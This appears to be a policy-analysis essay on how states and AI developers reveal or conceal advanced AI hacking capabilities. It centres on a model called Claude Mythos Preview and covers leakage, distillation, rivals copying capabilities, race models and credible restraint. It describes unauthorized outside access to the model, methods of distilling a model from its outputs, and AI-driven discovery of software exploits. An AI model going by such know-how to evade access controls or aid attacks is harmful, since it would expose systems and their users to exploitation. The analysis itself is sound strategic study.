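Theft is a greater risk for AI models than for aircraft, because an army that captures a new aircraft still has to build a factory to copy it, while a thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them.

The table ranks the main signals roughly from the least leakage to the most:

| Signal | That it is possible | Method | Outputs | The model | Countermeasures |
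|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | a suspicion | nothing | nothing | nothing | very little |
| Compute holdings | very little | rough scale | nothing | nothing | where to strike |
| Mathematical proof | a lot | very little | the finished proof | nothing | very little |
| Outside test with published scores | a lot | very little | evaluators only | some risk of theft | some weak points |
| Published software flaws | a lot | very little | a few reports | nothing | fixes for those flaws |
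| Access for partners | a lot | some | a great many | more risk of theft | fixes for many flaws |

Staying ambiguous about the capability reveals the least to rivals, but it is also the weakest evidence that the capability exists. Mathematical proofs offer an unusually good tradeoff, because they are strong evidence and contain little that a rival could use in a conflict. How much a test reveals depends on what rivals can see. If the evaluator publishes only scores, rivals learn mainly how good the model is and where it struggles. A rival that watches the model attack the rival's own servers gets a complete record of the model's tactics, which is far more useful for defense.

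### When states reveal secret weapons

Most military equipment still works after an enemy learns about it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, contrast a new tank with what they call clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once the enemy understands them. For example, if the United States can disable North Korean missiles by hacking them, North Korea could fix the weakness as soon as it identified it. But a country that keeps such a weapon secret gives up its deterrent effect.

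Most earlier scholars thought that states had little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argued that revealing them can benefit a state in a long peacetime rivalry. They expect a state to reveal a capability that is not unique, and so can be replaced, when the rival is unlikely to respond with effective countermeasures.

A short calculation shows how these conditions work together. Let *q* be the chance that the holder will need the capability in a war, and *c* the chance that a rival who knows about it will counter it in time. Let V be its value in that war and S the value of the best replacement. The expected military loss from revealing it is

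q × c × (V − S).

Suppose q = 0.2, c = 0.9 and V = 100. If the best replacement is worth 10, the expected loss is 16.2. If it is worth 80, the expected loss is 3.6. A holder that expects a political gain worth 10 should therefore reveal the capability only in the second case. A slow rival also reduces the expected loss. If c is 0.3 and the best replacement is worth 10, the expected loss is 5.4.

Two cases from the early 1980s show a state hiding one capability and revealing another. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a program called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet command of its forces, including nuclear ones. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the Americans kept quiet. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying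 about it. Green and Long note that the ability to intercept those messages was useful but hardly unique. To block further interception, the Soviets would have needed new procedures and encryption, which would have been expensive, and their air defense forces would probably have resisted the change.

### Hunting Soviet submarines

*Conceal or Reveal* tests its theory on American efforts to find Soviet missile submarines and reports that the history confirms it. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, an earlier article by the same two scholars, explains how the tracking worked. Sound can travel very far through one layer of the deep ocean with little loss of clarity. By placing underwater microphones to take advantage of this, the US Navy could detect submarines hundreds of miles away.

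Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. The microphones showed the Navy roughly where to look, and a quiet American submarine could then follow the Soviet one, sometimes for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with Soviet submarines they were following at least three times.

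American leaders kept this ability secret because they feared the Soviets would build quieter submarines. A spy ring then told the Soviets about it, and Green and Long write that the United States needed years to recover some of what it had lost.

Soviet submarines also began to stay closer to home. A new class in the 1970s carried missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet waters, where other forces could protect the submarines. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, notes that the Soviets kept their submarines closer because Western tracking was improving, even though the submarines could now travel farther.

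In the 1980s the United States became much more open about targeting Soviet missile submarines. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes a strategy of targeting them to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a war. American analysts believed the Soviets planned to hold their submarine missiles in reserve, so a threat to that reserve would strengthen deterrence.

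By then the two conditions were more favorable. The Navy had several ways to find submarines, including ships that towed sensitive sonar, microphones it could lay quickly near Soviet waters and, reportedly, taps on Soviet undersea cables. Losing any one of them would have mattered less than before. The Soviets had already moved their submarines, so they had fewer easy responses left. And the Americans revealed the threat without revealing most of the methods, many of which are still classified.

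The case fits the theory but is weaker evidence than it looks. Spies had already exposed part of the secret, so Washington gave up less by disclosing it than it would have if the secret had been intact. The Navy was also expanding, and a public plan to hunt submarines may have helped it justify new ships.

The holder of a weapon can sometimes reveal what it does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were real, but apparently fed them false details about the technology. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Brodie describes a simpler precaution from the Second World War. The US Navy had artillery shells that exploded automatically near their target, and for almost two years it used them only at sea, where the enemy could not recover a dud.

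### Copying, provocation and crises

*Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange between two critics and Green and Long, discusses the risk of technological diffusion, the spread of know-how to others. A rival that copies a weapon gains an advantage of its own, whereas countermeasures cancel the holder's advantage. The know-how can also reach states and criminals that the holder never meant to signal to. In the calculation above, diffusion would be an additional loss that the holder might suffer even if no war came.

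Green and Long's conditions cover part of this danger, since others can learn little from a capability that many states already have. The conditions are less help with a capability that its holder can easily replace but nobody else has yet, such as an AI system that finds a new software flaw whenever it loses an old one.

Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, treats revelation as a way to influence how a rival spends its money. A state might reveal that its work on autonomy is further along than others thought, so that the rival rushes to respond at great expense. It might also show off a technology that it knows is a dead end and hope that the rival pursues it. Mahnken would first ask:

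- how much the rival thinks the capability matters;
- how its bureaucracy will respond;
- how quickly it could counter the capability;
- how much effort that would take;
- how soon the holder could take the next step itself.

The question about the next step is especially relevant to AI, because a developer that expects a much better model within months loses little by revealing the current one. But Mahnken's strategy is a poor fit for a holder that wants its rival to hold back, because it is meant to provoke a reaction. A rival that discovers it has pursued a dead end will also be slower to believe the next claim, even if that one is true.

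Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a 2024 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, used a formal model to ask when a state should reveal a secret capability during a crisis. The model gives three situations:

- A state that is much stronger than its rival realizes can reveal a weapon instead of putting direct military pressure on the rival.
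- When two states are about equally strong, a revelation can make a reckless leader reconsider.
- A state that has done badly in another war can reveal something new to make up for it. Jensen and colleagues expect this of Russia because of its performance in Ukraine.

Leakage matters less in a crisis if the rival can't respond before the crisis ends. Brodie generally opposed revealing anything that an enemy could counter quickly, but he made an exception for a weapon that could delay a planned attack or win an immediate concession. A state could use software exploits this way. If it had published hash commitments months earlier, it could privately show the rival the file behind one of them and prove that it had held that exploit since then. It would probably lose the exploit, but the rival still wouldn't know what was in the other files.

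### Which AI secrets a holder can afford to reveal

Revealing a particular way into a rival's power grid is risky, because the rival can close it and the holder may not have another. Revealing the general ability to find such openings is much safer, because reporting one software flaw closes that opening but leaves the model just as good at finding others.

Suppose a state knows of 50 exploitable flaws in a rival's systems and its AI model finds ten more each month. If the state reveals five and the rival fixes them, the model will find another five in about two weeks. The rival can't counter the model's skill as quickly as it can fix those flaws, because it would have to strengthen or disconnect many systems, some of which may be decades old.

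This works only while there are enough flaws left to find. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and other partners were searching their own software. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that there may be a huge but finite pool of flaws, which defenders can eventually fix, or that each new model may find kinds of flaw nobody had imagined. The capability is fully replenishable only in the second case.

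Secret flaws also lose value when others find them. In April 2026, Stamos expected that open-weight models would take about six months to catch up at finding flaws. A holder that expects this gives up less by revealing a flaw now.

The holder can also choose who gets the countermeasures first. ChinaTalk quotes China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC, who complained that Project Glasswing left Chinese companies out. China's banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the same open-source software as the partners, but Chinese companies had to find and fix the flaws by themselves. They can install open-source fixes once these become public, but they remain exposed until then, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. The demonstration may therefore put a rival outside the program in more danger for a while. Leaving the rival out preserves more of the deterrent,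 but it also gives the rival a reason to see a defensive program as hostile.

Revealing a new training method is much more dangerous than revealing a few flaws. Competitors could use the method to improve their own models, and the holder can't take it back.

### What escaped around Claude Mythos Preview

In late March 2026, about two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, human error and a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft blog post about the model. The draft called it "a step change" and warned about its hacking skills. According to an article that ChinaTalk translated, leaked documents also described a new tier of models "larger than Opus", which gave competitors a hint about the method.

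This was an ordinary security failure. Signaling contributed only indirectly, since Anthropic would probably not have written the post if it hadn't planned an announcement. The lasting harm was probably small, because the company soon published much of the same information itself.

Also in late March, Anthropic accidentally released nearly 2,000 source code files, containing over 500,000 lines, from its programming tool Claude Code. The security researcher Aaron Turner thought the leak would help adversaries copy an American advantage sooner, according to an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, translated by ChinaTalk.

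This leak happened during a routine product update and had nothing to do with signaling. The files contained scaffolding but no model, so competitors could learn how Anthropic turns a model into a working agent. That is useful, but they would still need a model as good as Anthropic's, so Turner's warning seems too strong.

The most serious report was about access to Mythos Preview itself. On April 21 Bloomberg reported that a few people in a private chat group had been using the model since the day it was announced. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group then used information about Anthropic's practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor, to guess where the model was. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

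The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating, but its statement did not confirm the access. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the reported access had affected its core systems or gone beyond one vendor's environment. If the report is right, outsiders gained access to outputs, but nothing in the report suggests that they copied the weights.

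Weak security made this possible, though the announcement may have added to the group's interest. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, said a leak was bound to happen given the number of people with access, which he put in the thousands across the partner companies. However, the group reportedly got access through a contractor, not one of the partners. Lindner also asserted that China must already have breached the model, but he gave no evidence.

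Rivals probably learned more from Anthropic's announcement than from these accidents, because in it the company disclosed that such a model was possible and roughly how it had come about.

### Distillation

In distillation, the training of one AI model on another's outputs, the developer of the weaker model (the student) sends a large number of prompts to the stronger one (the teacher) and collects the answers. It then adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more likely. In mathematical terms, it minimizes

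−Σ log p(next token | prompt and earlier tokens),

where the sum covers every token in the teacher's answers and *p* is the probability that the student gives to that token. The student learns from worked solutions, which usually takes much less compute than discovering them by trial and error. It doesn't receive the teacher's weights, and it may remain weak at tasks that the prompts didn't cover.

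The price of the outputs is unlikely to stop anyone from distilling the model. Anthropic set a price of $125 per million output tokens for its partners, so a billion tokens would cost $125,000, plus the cost of the prompts. A developer that wants to prevent distillation therefore has to control who can use the model and how much.

Some Chinese commentators thought that withholding Mythos Preview would do this. Founder Park, a GeekPark publication for entrepreneurs, argued that if leading companies stop selling their best models, weaker labs will be unable to distill them and will struggle to find out how they solve problems. In the article, which ChinaTalk translated, Founder Park called it an illusion to assume that other companies, especially Chinese ones, would soon catch up.

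The argument is right about a model that stays inside the lab, but frontier companies often sell a comparable one within months, and competitors can then distill it. Anyone can also train a model on published demonstrations, such as the Lean code that Alpöge released for the Riemann hypothesis. A student model probably learns less from finished proofs than from complete records of the work, which would include the failed attempts and how the original model corrected them.

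Giving partners access reopens the route, though the developer can monitor it. The developer knows who the partners are, can record how much they use the model, and can cut off anyone who seems to be collecting answers for training. But one partner, Google, builds competing models. The chat group also reportedly still had access two weeks after the announcement, which suggests that Anthropic's monitoring had gaps.

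Evaluators see fewer outputs than partners do, but they may hold more valuable ones. The British AI Security Institute let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks, so ten attempts could leave up to a billion tokens of records showing a model carrying out long attacks. A rival training its own hacking agent would find those records much more useful than answers to ordinary questions. An evaluator could delete the records and keep only the scores, but then nobody could later check the attempts for cheating.

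## Whether rivals copy what they are shown

Leaked information helps a rival that has already decided to build the same capability, but a signal can also lead a rival to make that decision. A government that sees proof that AI can break into well-tested software may start its own program, and the demonstration would then have shortened the holder's lead.

A signal causes this kind of imitation only if four things are true:

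1. The signal makes the rival more confident that the capability is feasible, or more worried about lacking it.
2. The rival was holding off because it lacked that confidence or worry.
3. The rival has the chips, people and money to build the capability.
4. The rival responds by building it, and not only by improving its defenses, bargaining or waiting.

If a holder puts the chances at 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, each given that the earlier conditions hold, the chance that its signal starts a new program is

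0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.11.

The 0.3 applies to a rival that was probably building the capability anyway. For a rival that had doubted it was possible, the figure might be 0.8, which would raise the result to about 0.30.

A signal can also speed up a rival's existing program. If the rival would have caught up in 12 months and now needs only nine, the holder has lost a quarter of the time in which its lead could deter anyone.

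### Earlier demonstrations and boasts

The United States already had a satellite program when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that President Eisenhower had chosen not to hurry it. After Sputnik he made it a priority again, and the first American satellite went up four months later. The Soviet demonstration therefore sped up work that was already under way.

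The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also boasted that month that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would conclude it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, but the United States responded by building missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had over 1,000.

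False claims, like true ones, can therefore provoke imitation. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly disclosing what it had. That is probably right, but proof would have revealed how weak the Soviet missile force was, which Khrushchev wanted to hide.

South Africa kept its nuclear weapons program secret and so avoided prompting its rivals to build their own. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990. But secrecy doesn't always prevent imitation, because a rival may imagine the worst. American scientists worked on the atomic bomb partly because they didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

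The best-known case in AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company released several smaller versions first and withheld the largest until November because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. But it had published a paper describing the design, and in August two young computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size. They had trained it with about $50,000 of cloud computing to show that others could do it too.

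This was clearly imitation, since they set out to copy a specific model that OpenAI was withholding. The case is weaker evidence about 2026, when training a leading model costs far more than two people could afford. But it suggests that withholding a model does little to prevent copying if the method is public and the copy is cheap to make.

### What was already under way in April 2026

OpenAI probably did not copy the idea for a similar model, or for a limited release, from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. An update to Axios' story on the announcement, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, reported that OpenAI was finalizing such a model, according to a source familiar with the matter. OpenAI planned to offer it only to a small set of companies, through a program that already existed.

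Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would release comparable models in six to 18 months. By June, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 was already close to the early version of Mythos Preview. Developers need months to train and test a leading model, so most of the work on GPT-5.5 must have come before Mythos Preview was announced, which makes the speed of its release weak evidence of copying.

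The same reasoning applies to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says that security researchers found it as good as Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios, though it trailed Anthropic and OpenAI in other areas. Z.ai was probably working on the model well before April, though it could have added some training on hacking in the last few weeks before release.

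Anthropic's explanation that the hacking skills were partly a by-product of general improvements also points to parallel development. If it is right, any company that kept improving its general models would eventually have gained those skills, whether or not it had heard of Mythos Preview. And if AISLE is right that small open models could recognize several of the published flaws, part of the ability was already widely available.

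The leading AI developers were already trying to build better models as fast as they could. Doubt was not holding them back, so the imitation argument mostly fails for them. The announcement may have led them to put more effort into hacking skills, but their release dates can't show how much.

### "China's version of Mythos"

The argument fits 360 Security Technology, a Chinese cybersecurity company, better. On June 24, eleven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, its founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented Tulongfeng, an AI tool that automatically looks for software vulnerabilities. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he called it "China's version of Mythos". He said that such a powerful weapon "cannot be held only by others".

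Zhou worried most about what he called "one-way transparency", in which American organizations could use models like Mythos to scan software and critical systems while Chinese companies had nothing comparable. This closely fits the imitation argument, because he cites the signal as his reason for building.

But he had other reasons to make the comparison. His company sells security products to the Chinese government and to businesses, and Mythos was the most famous name in the field. Eleven weeks is also a short time to build such a tool from nothing. Zhou said it combined AI models with the company's security expertise, vulnerability databases and automated tools, and the company probably already had much of that. Anthropic's announcement probably influenced the product's goal and timing more than its engineering.

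Other Chinese observers also took the announcement seriously. ChinaTalk found that few loudly doubted Anthropic's claims about the model. The IDC analysts, who had complained about China's exclusion from Project Glasswing, expected it to widen a "generational gap" in skills such as finding previously unknown flaws. They wrote that Chinese security companies would have to develop the technology on their own, with too few AI security experts and no mature examples to learn from.

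IDC's analysis suggests that a rival may build a capability because it has been denied access, and not only because it has seen the capability demonstrated. A Chinese bank that could pay Anthropic to scan its software would have less need for a Chinese alternative. But selling access would give Chinese developers outputs to study and use for distillation. Excluding a rival therefore reduces leakage but gives the rival a stronger motive to build its own version.

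Fear of attack was another motive. Sources told Reuters in July that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). A government with that fear has reason to want its own system even if the holder promises restraint.

In October, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the abilities of models like Mythos had prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions. This is the most direct evidence of imitation, though the article doesn't identify the companies or cover what they would have built otherwise.

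### Limited means and mixed responses

Chinese developers had the people and the motive, but American export controls limited their supply of advanced chips. In his June speech, Zhou estimated that Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in basic ability. The controls tightened later in the year. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that major Chinese releases, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5, were being delayed by new American rules on the use of overseas data centers and by OpenAI and Anthropic's stronger measures against distillation.

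A rival may be able to copy what a model does without copying the model itself. Zhou said that China could not risk waiting for its models to catch up, so his company relied on many tools working together. He compared the American approach to raising a genius hacker and his own to organizing a professional team. He claimed that this gave Tulongfeng abilities equivalent to Mythos's.

The company's figures don't establish that. It said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3%. The authorities may not have checked the rest yet, and the count is weak evidence of how serious the flaws are or whether the tool could exploit them. But a government doesn't need to match the best American model to get a useful weapon, so a shortage of chips may change how rivals copy a capability more than it stops them from copying it.

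Offensive capability is also hard to separate from defensive capability. Zhou presented a second tool, Yitianzhen, that automates defense, and he described AI that finds vulnerabilities as useful both for protecting critical infrastructure and for gaining an offensive advantage. A government that built such a system only to find and fix flaws in its own software could also use it to find flaws in other people's software.

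A rival that builds the capability can still bargain. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne. A rival may even build the capability partly in order to bargain, since it has more to offer if it can agree to give the capability up.

### Copying the decision to withhold

A rival can also imitate the holder's restraint. Two developments in the summer of 2026 looked like such imitation, but both also had other causes.

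In June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6, its most capable model, to only a small group of vetted partners. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the public launch at the request of the US government, which was worried about misuse. After more testing and meetings with officials, OpenAI scheduled the launch for July 9. So OpenAI was not simply copying Anthropic, though Anthropic's example may have influenced the government. Elon Musk's company released its leading model, Grok 4.5, to the public in the same week.

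The other development was in China. In the month before July 8, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times reports that they also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offense. The dates allow several explanations:

- In April, the month of Anthropic's announcement, the Chinese government ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders. Beijing was therefore already trying to keep AI technology at home.
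- In May, Chinese legal experts proposed barring the most sensitive models from public release or restricting them to domestic use. They did so after Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview but before Washington restricted any Anthropic model.
- On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most advanced models. The Chinese talks took place at about the same time or soon after.

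The experts' proposal is the best evidence that Anthropic's example mattered, since it resembles what the company had just done. But the talks look more like a response to American export controls and a continuation of China's own controls.

The formal proposal that China published on October 16 was also quite different from Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had restricted who could use its model at all, whereas Beijing mainly wanted to oversee who could run Chinese technology on foreign computers. The proposal would control exports of 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. But it would let foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services, and it would exempt technology that developers had already made public.

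Chinese companies also kept releasing models openly. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by October 22 DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in a July speech China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source but also for security and control. Webster thinks the government has yet to decide how to balance the two. Cheap open models have won Chinese companies many foreign customers, which gives them a strong commercial reason not to follow Anthropic.

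### What race models predict

If a signal draws more rivals into a race, or if rivals learn from it how far ahead or behind they are, they may build less carefully. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) studied this in *Racing to the Precipice*, using a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

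Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ, while losing is worth (1 − e) × s. The leader is safe from a challenge when these are equal:

s − Δ = (1 − e) × s, which gives s = Δ/e.

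At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. A leader that is 0.9 ahead faces a risk of 10%. A close race is therefore very dangerous if both sides know that it is close.

The effect of information depends on enmity and on how much capabilities vary. The model's formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
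|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In the first case, telling teams each other's capabilities raises the risk from 33% to 42%. Teams that know only their own capability take big risks only when they are weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. Once they know each other's capabilities, even two strong teams will take risks if their capabilities are close. In the second case, enmity is lower and capabilities vary less, and the same information reduces the risk from 78% to 67%.

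If imitation adds a third competing team and everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk rises from 42% to 53%.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to a similar model with two states. If one state's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × d)),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With d = 0.1, the leading state wins about 52% of the time if m = 1, 65% if m = 6 and 88% if m = 20.

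In the main example, with enmity of 0.9, knowing each other's capabilities makes the states safer when *m* is below about 6 and less safe when it is above. When *m* is low, luck matters a lot and cutting corners gains a state little, so two close rivals can stay careful. A state that learns it is far behind may also stop taking desperate risks. When *m* is high, small leads are decisive, and the danger from close rivals outweighs this benefit.

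They expect a lead to matter more when a technology improves on an existing one, and less in early research, when nobody knows what will work. AI developers in 2026 were mostly improving systems of a known kind, and the leading American companies were only months apart. If the model applies to them, precise news about each other's progress would probably make them less careful. But nobody has measured *m* for AI. The states in the model also race for a single prize, whereas an AI developer that loses one round can try again with its next system.

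Neither model can show whether a signal would lead a rival to start building, because in both, every side is already in the race. Both also compare settings in which all sides have the same kind of information, whereas a signal may reveal only the holder's position. The models are therefore more useful for judging how a signal would affect the safety of existing programs than for testing the imitation argument.

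### When a signal discourages a rival

The same models show how a demonstration could make a rival give up. In the first case in the table, the leading team has a one-in-four chance of being so far ahead that it can take full precautions without fear of losing. The other team would then gain nothing by taking fewer precautions. The 42% average comes entirely from the remaining races, where the risk averages about 56%. A signal that proves a large gap can therefore make a race safer, even when information makes races more dangerous on average.

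Emery-Xu and colleagues see this effect in the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but knew that they would start so far behind the nuclear powers that a race would be futile. Under the treaty, they could also get help with civilian nuclear technology and risked punishment if they built a bomb, so the gap was probably not their only reason for holding back.

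Whether a rival is discouraged also depends on how hostile the two sides are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a lagging state does not use a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivalry is only moderate or the state is not very capable. The finding does not cover a capable state in a bitter rivalry, which fairly describes China in its AI competition with the United States. Zhou openly acknowledged a large gap and took it as a reason to hurry.

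The gap also has to last, because a rival that expects to catch up within a year has little reason to abandon its program. Graham's forecast gave competitors a rough date for catching up. A holder that wanted to discourage rivals would do better to show an advantage they can't match quickly, such as much more compute. But this is more likely to work on a smaller company choosing its next product than on a government that believes its security is at stake. The company can invest in something else, while the government may decide that even a second-rate system is better than none.

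## Convincing rivals that the capability will stay unused

A government that settles for a second-rate AI system of its own probably expects the holder of a better one to use it eventually. The same expectation ruins deterrence, as the economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats. The threat "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also believes "And if you stop I won't." An enemy who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. If he expects an attack anyway, he has more reason to do what the threat forbids, and to do it sooner.

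As calculated earlier, a threat's weight is *a* × (*r* − *u*) × *L*, where *r* is the chance of fielding the system after a provocation and *u* is the chance of fielding it without one. If *u* is as high as *r*, the threat has no weight, however good the system is.

Schelling thought that time helps a deterrent threat, because each day without shooting confirms the promise to hold fire while the rival stays back. This works less well for AI, because a government would notice a failed power grid but might never notice an AI agent quietly copying its files. A year without visible attacks is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than a year without gunfire.

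### Why readiness makes restraint harder to believe

A holder that proves it could field its system tomorrow makes its threat stronger and its promise weaker. It has already paid most of the cost of fielding, so little holds it back, and the rival would get no warning if it changed its mind. Suppose L = 100 and r = 0.6, and that the rival's other beliefs depend on the conversion time as follows:

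| Conversion time | Able to field in time (a) | Fields unprovoked (u) | Weight of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.2 | 0.05 | 11 |
| Three months | 0.6 | 0.15 | 27 |
| One day | 0.95 | 0.45 | 14 |

If the rival would gain 20 from a provocation, only the holder with a conversion time of three months deters it. These figures are invented, but Tristan Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, found a similar pattern in how South Korea, Japan and North Korea used their nuclear programs to win concessions from the United States. A country with little nuclear technology could not convincingly threaten to build a bomb. A country very close to having a bomb had to do a great deal to convince Washington that it would stop if it got what it wanted. The best position was in between, which in all three cases meant being able to produce fissile material. Volpe describes bargaining leverage as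 an upside-down U in an NPS Foundation interview, *Tristan Volpe, PhD*.

A state that only wants to be left alone may need to reassure its rival less than one that demands concessions. The middle of the curve is also hard to locate for AI. The closest match is probably a finished general-purpose model without the tools, target research and practiced operators needed for a particular attack. But the remaining steps for an AI holder are short and mostly invisible, whereas a country that can make fissile material can stay at that stage for decades while inspectors watch.

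*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on how states coerce each other, calls this tension the assurance dilemma. It argues that assurance was more often the obstacle than a lack of credible threats when governments pressed South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran over their weapons programs. The targets feared punishment whatever they did, for three main reasons:

- The other side had tied several demands to one punishment, so giving way on one demand brought no relief.
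- An ally or a domestic faction might carry out the punishment anyway.
- A concession might reveal something that led to new demands.

The 2017 WannaCry attack shows what happens when a threat is made without any assurance. Criminals linked to North Korea locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. Nobody doubted the threat, because the harm was already under way. But victims had little reason to think that paying would get their files back, and after a week only about 300 had paid.

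The same lessons apply to the holder of an autonomous AI system. The holder should connect the threat to one clearly described act, and it needs control over every agency, ally and company that could field the system without its approval.

### Promising restraint from a position of dominance

Patell and Guest study the hardest version of the problem, in which the United States alone gets AI so powerful that it could overrun any adversary at little risk. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest doubt that it is possible, but an adversary that feared it might start a war to prevent it. They ask how the United States could convincingly promise not to threaten other countries' survival.

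One obstacle is the "power shift problem". The holder of the capability has to keep its promise even after it has become much stronger, when penalties that look large today may seem trivial. The other is the "type shift problem", which is that leaders and their aims change. A rival may also expect dominance itself to make the holder more aggressive.

The paper's appendices model this as a game. The rival can start a preventive war, in which each side loses *c*. If it waits, the holder gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. If the holder does, the rival loses *B*, while an aggressive holder gains *V* and a restrained one gains nothing. For illustration, *c* = 20, *V* = 50 and *B* = 200.

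Suppose the holder tries to prove its restraint by spending money it cannot recover. A restrained holder would pay up to 20, the cost of the war it avoids. An aggressive holder would pay up to 70, because it avoids the same war and then gains 50. The aggressive holder would therefore pay any price that the restrained holder would pay. This is the reverse of Spence's job market, since the dishonest sender here gains the most from being believed. Paying in installments fails for the same reason.

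A penalty for breaking its promise can deter the holder if the penalty is at least 50. Even an aggressive holder would then keep its word, so the rival would not need to know whether the holder was aggressive. But someone has to impose the penalty, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Other countries might no longer be able to impose one.

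Now let *p* be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive enough to ignore the penalty. The rival expects to lose p × B by waiting, so it waits only if

p ≤ c / B = 20 / 200 = 10%.

If each presidential election has a 5% chance of bringing in such a government, the total risk is just under 10% after two elections and about 14% after three, so a promise that was good enough through the second election would no longer be good enough after the third.

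Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which the rival is unsure of both the holder's abilities and its aims. Suppose the rival sees a 40% chance that the United States will get a decisive advantage and a 20% chance that it would then exploit that advantage. The combined risk is 8%, so the rival waits, and even modest reassurance helps keep the risk below the level at which the rival would attack. A holder that wants to deter has a harder task, because it needs the rival to be sure of the capability. If the rival becomes certain that the United States will get the advantage, the risk rises to 20% and the rival attacks.

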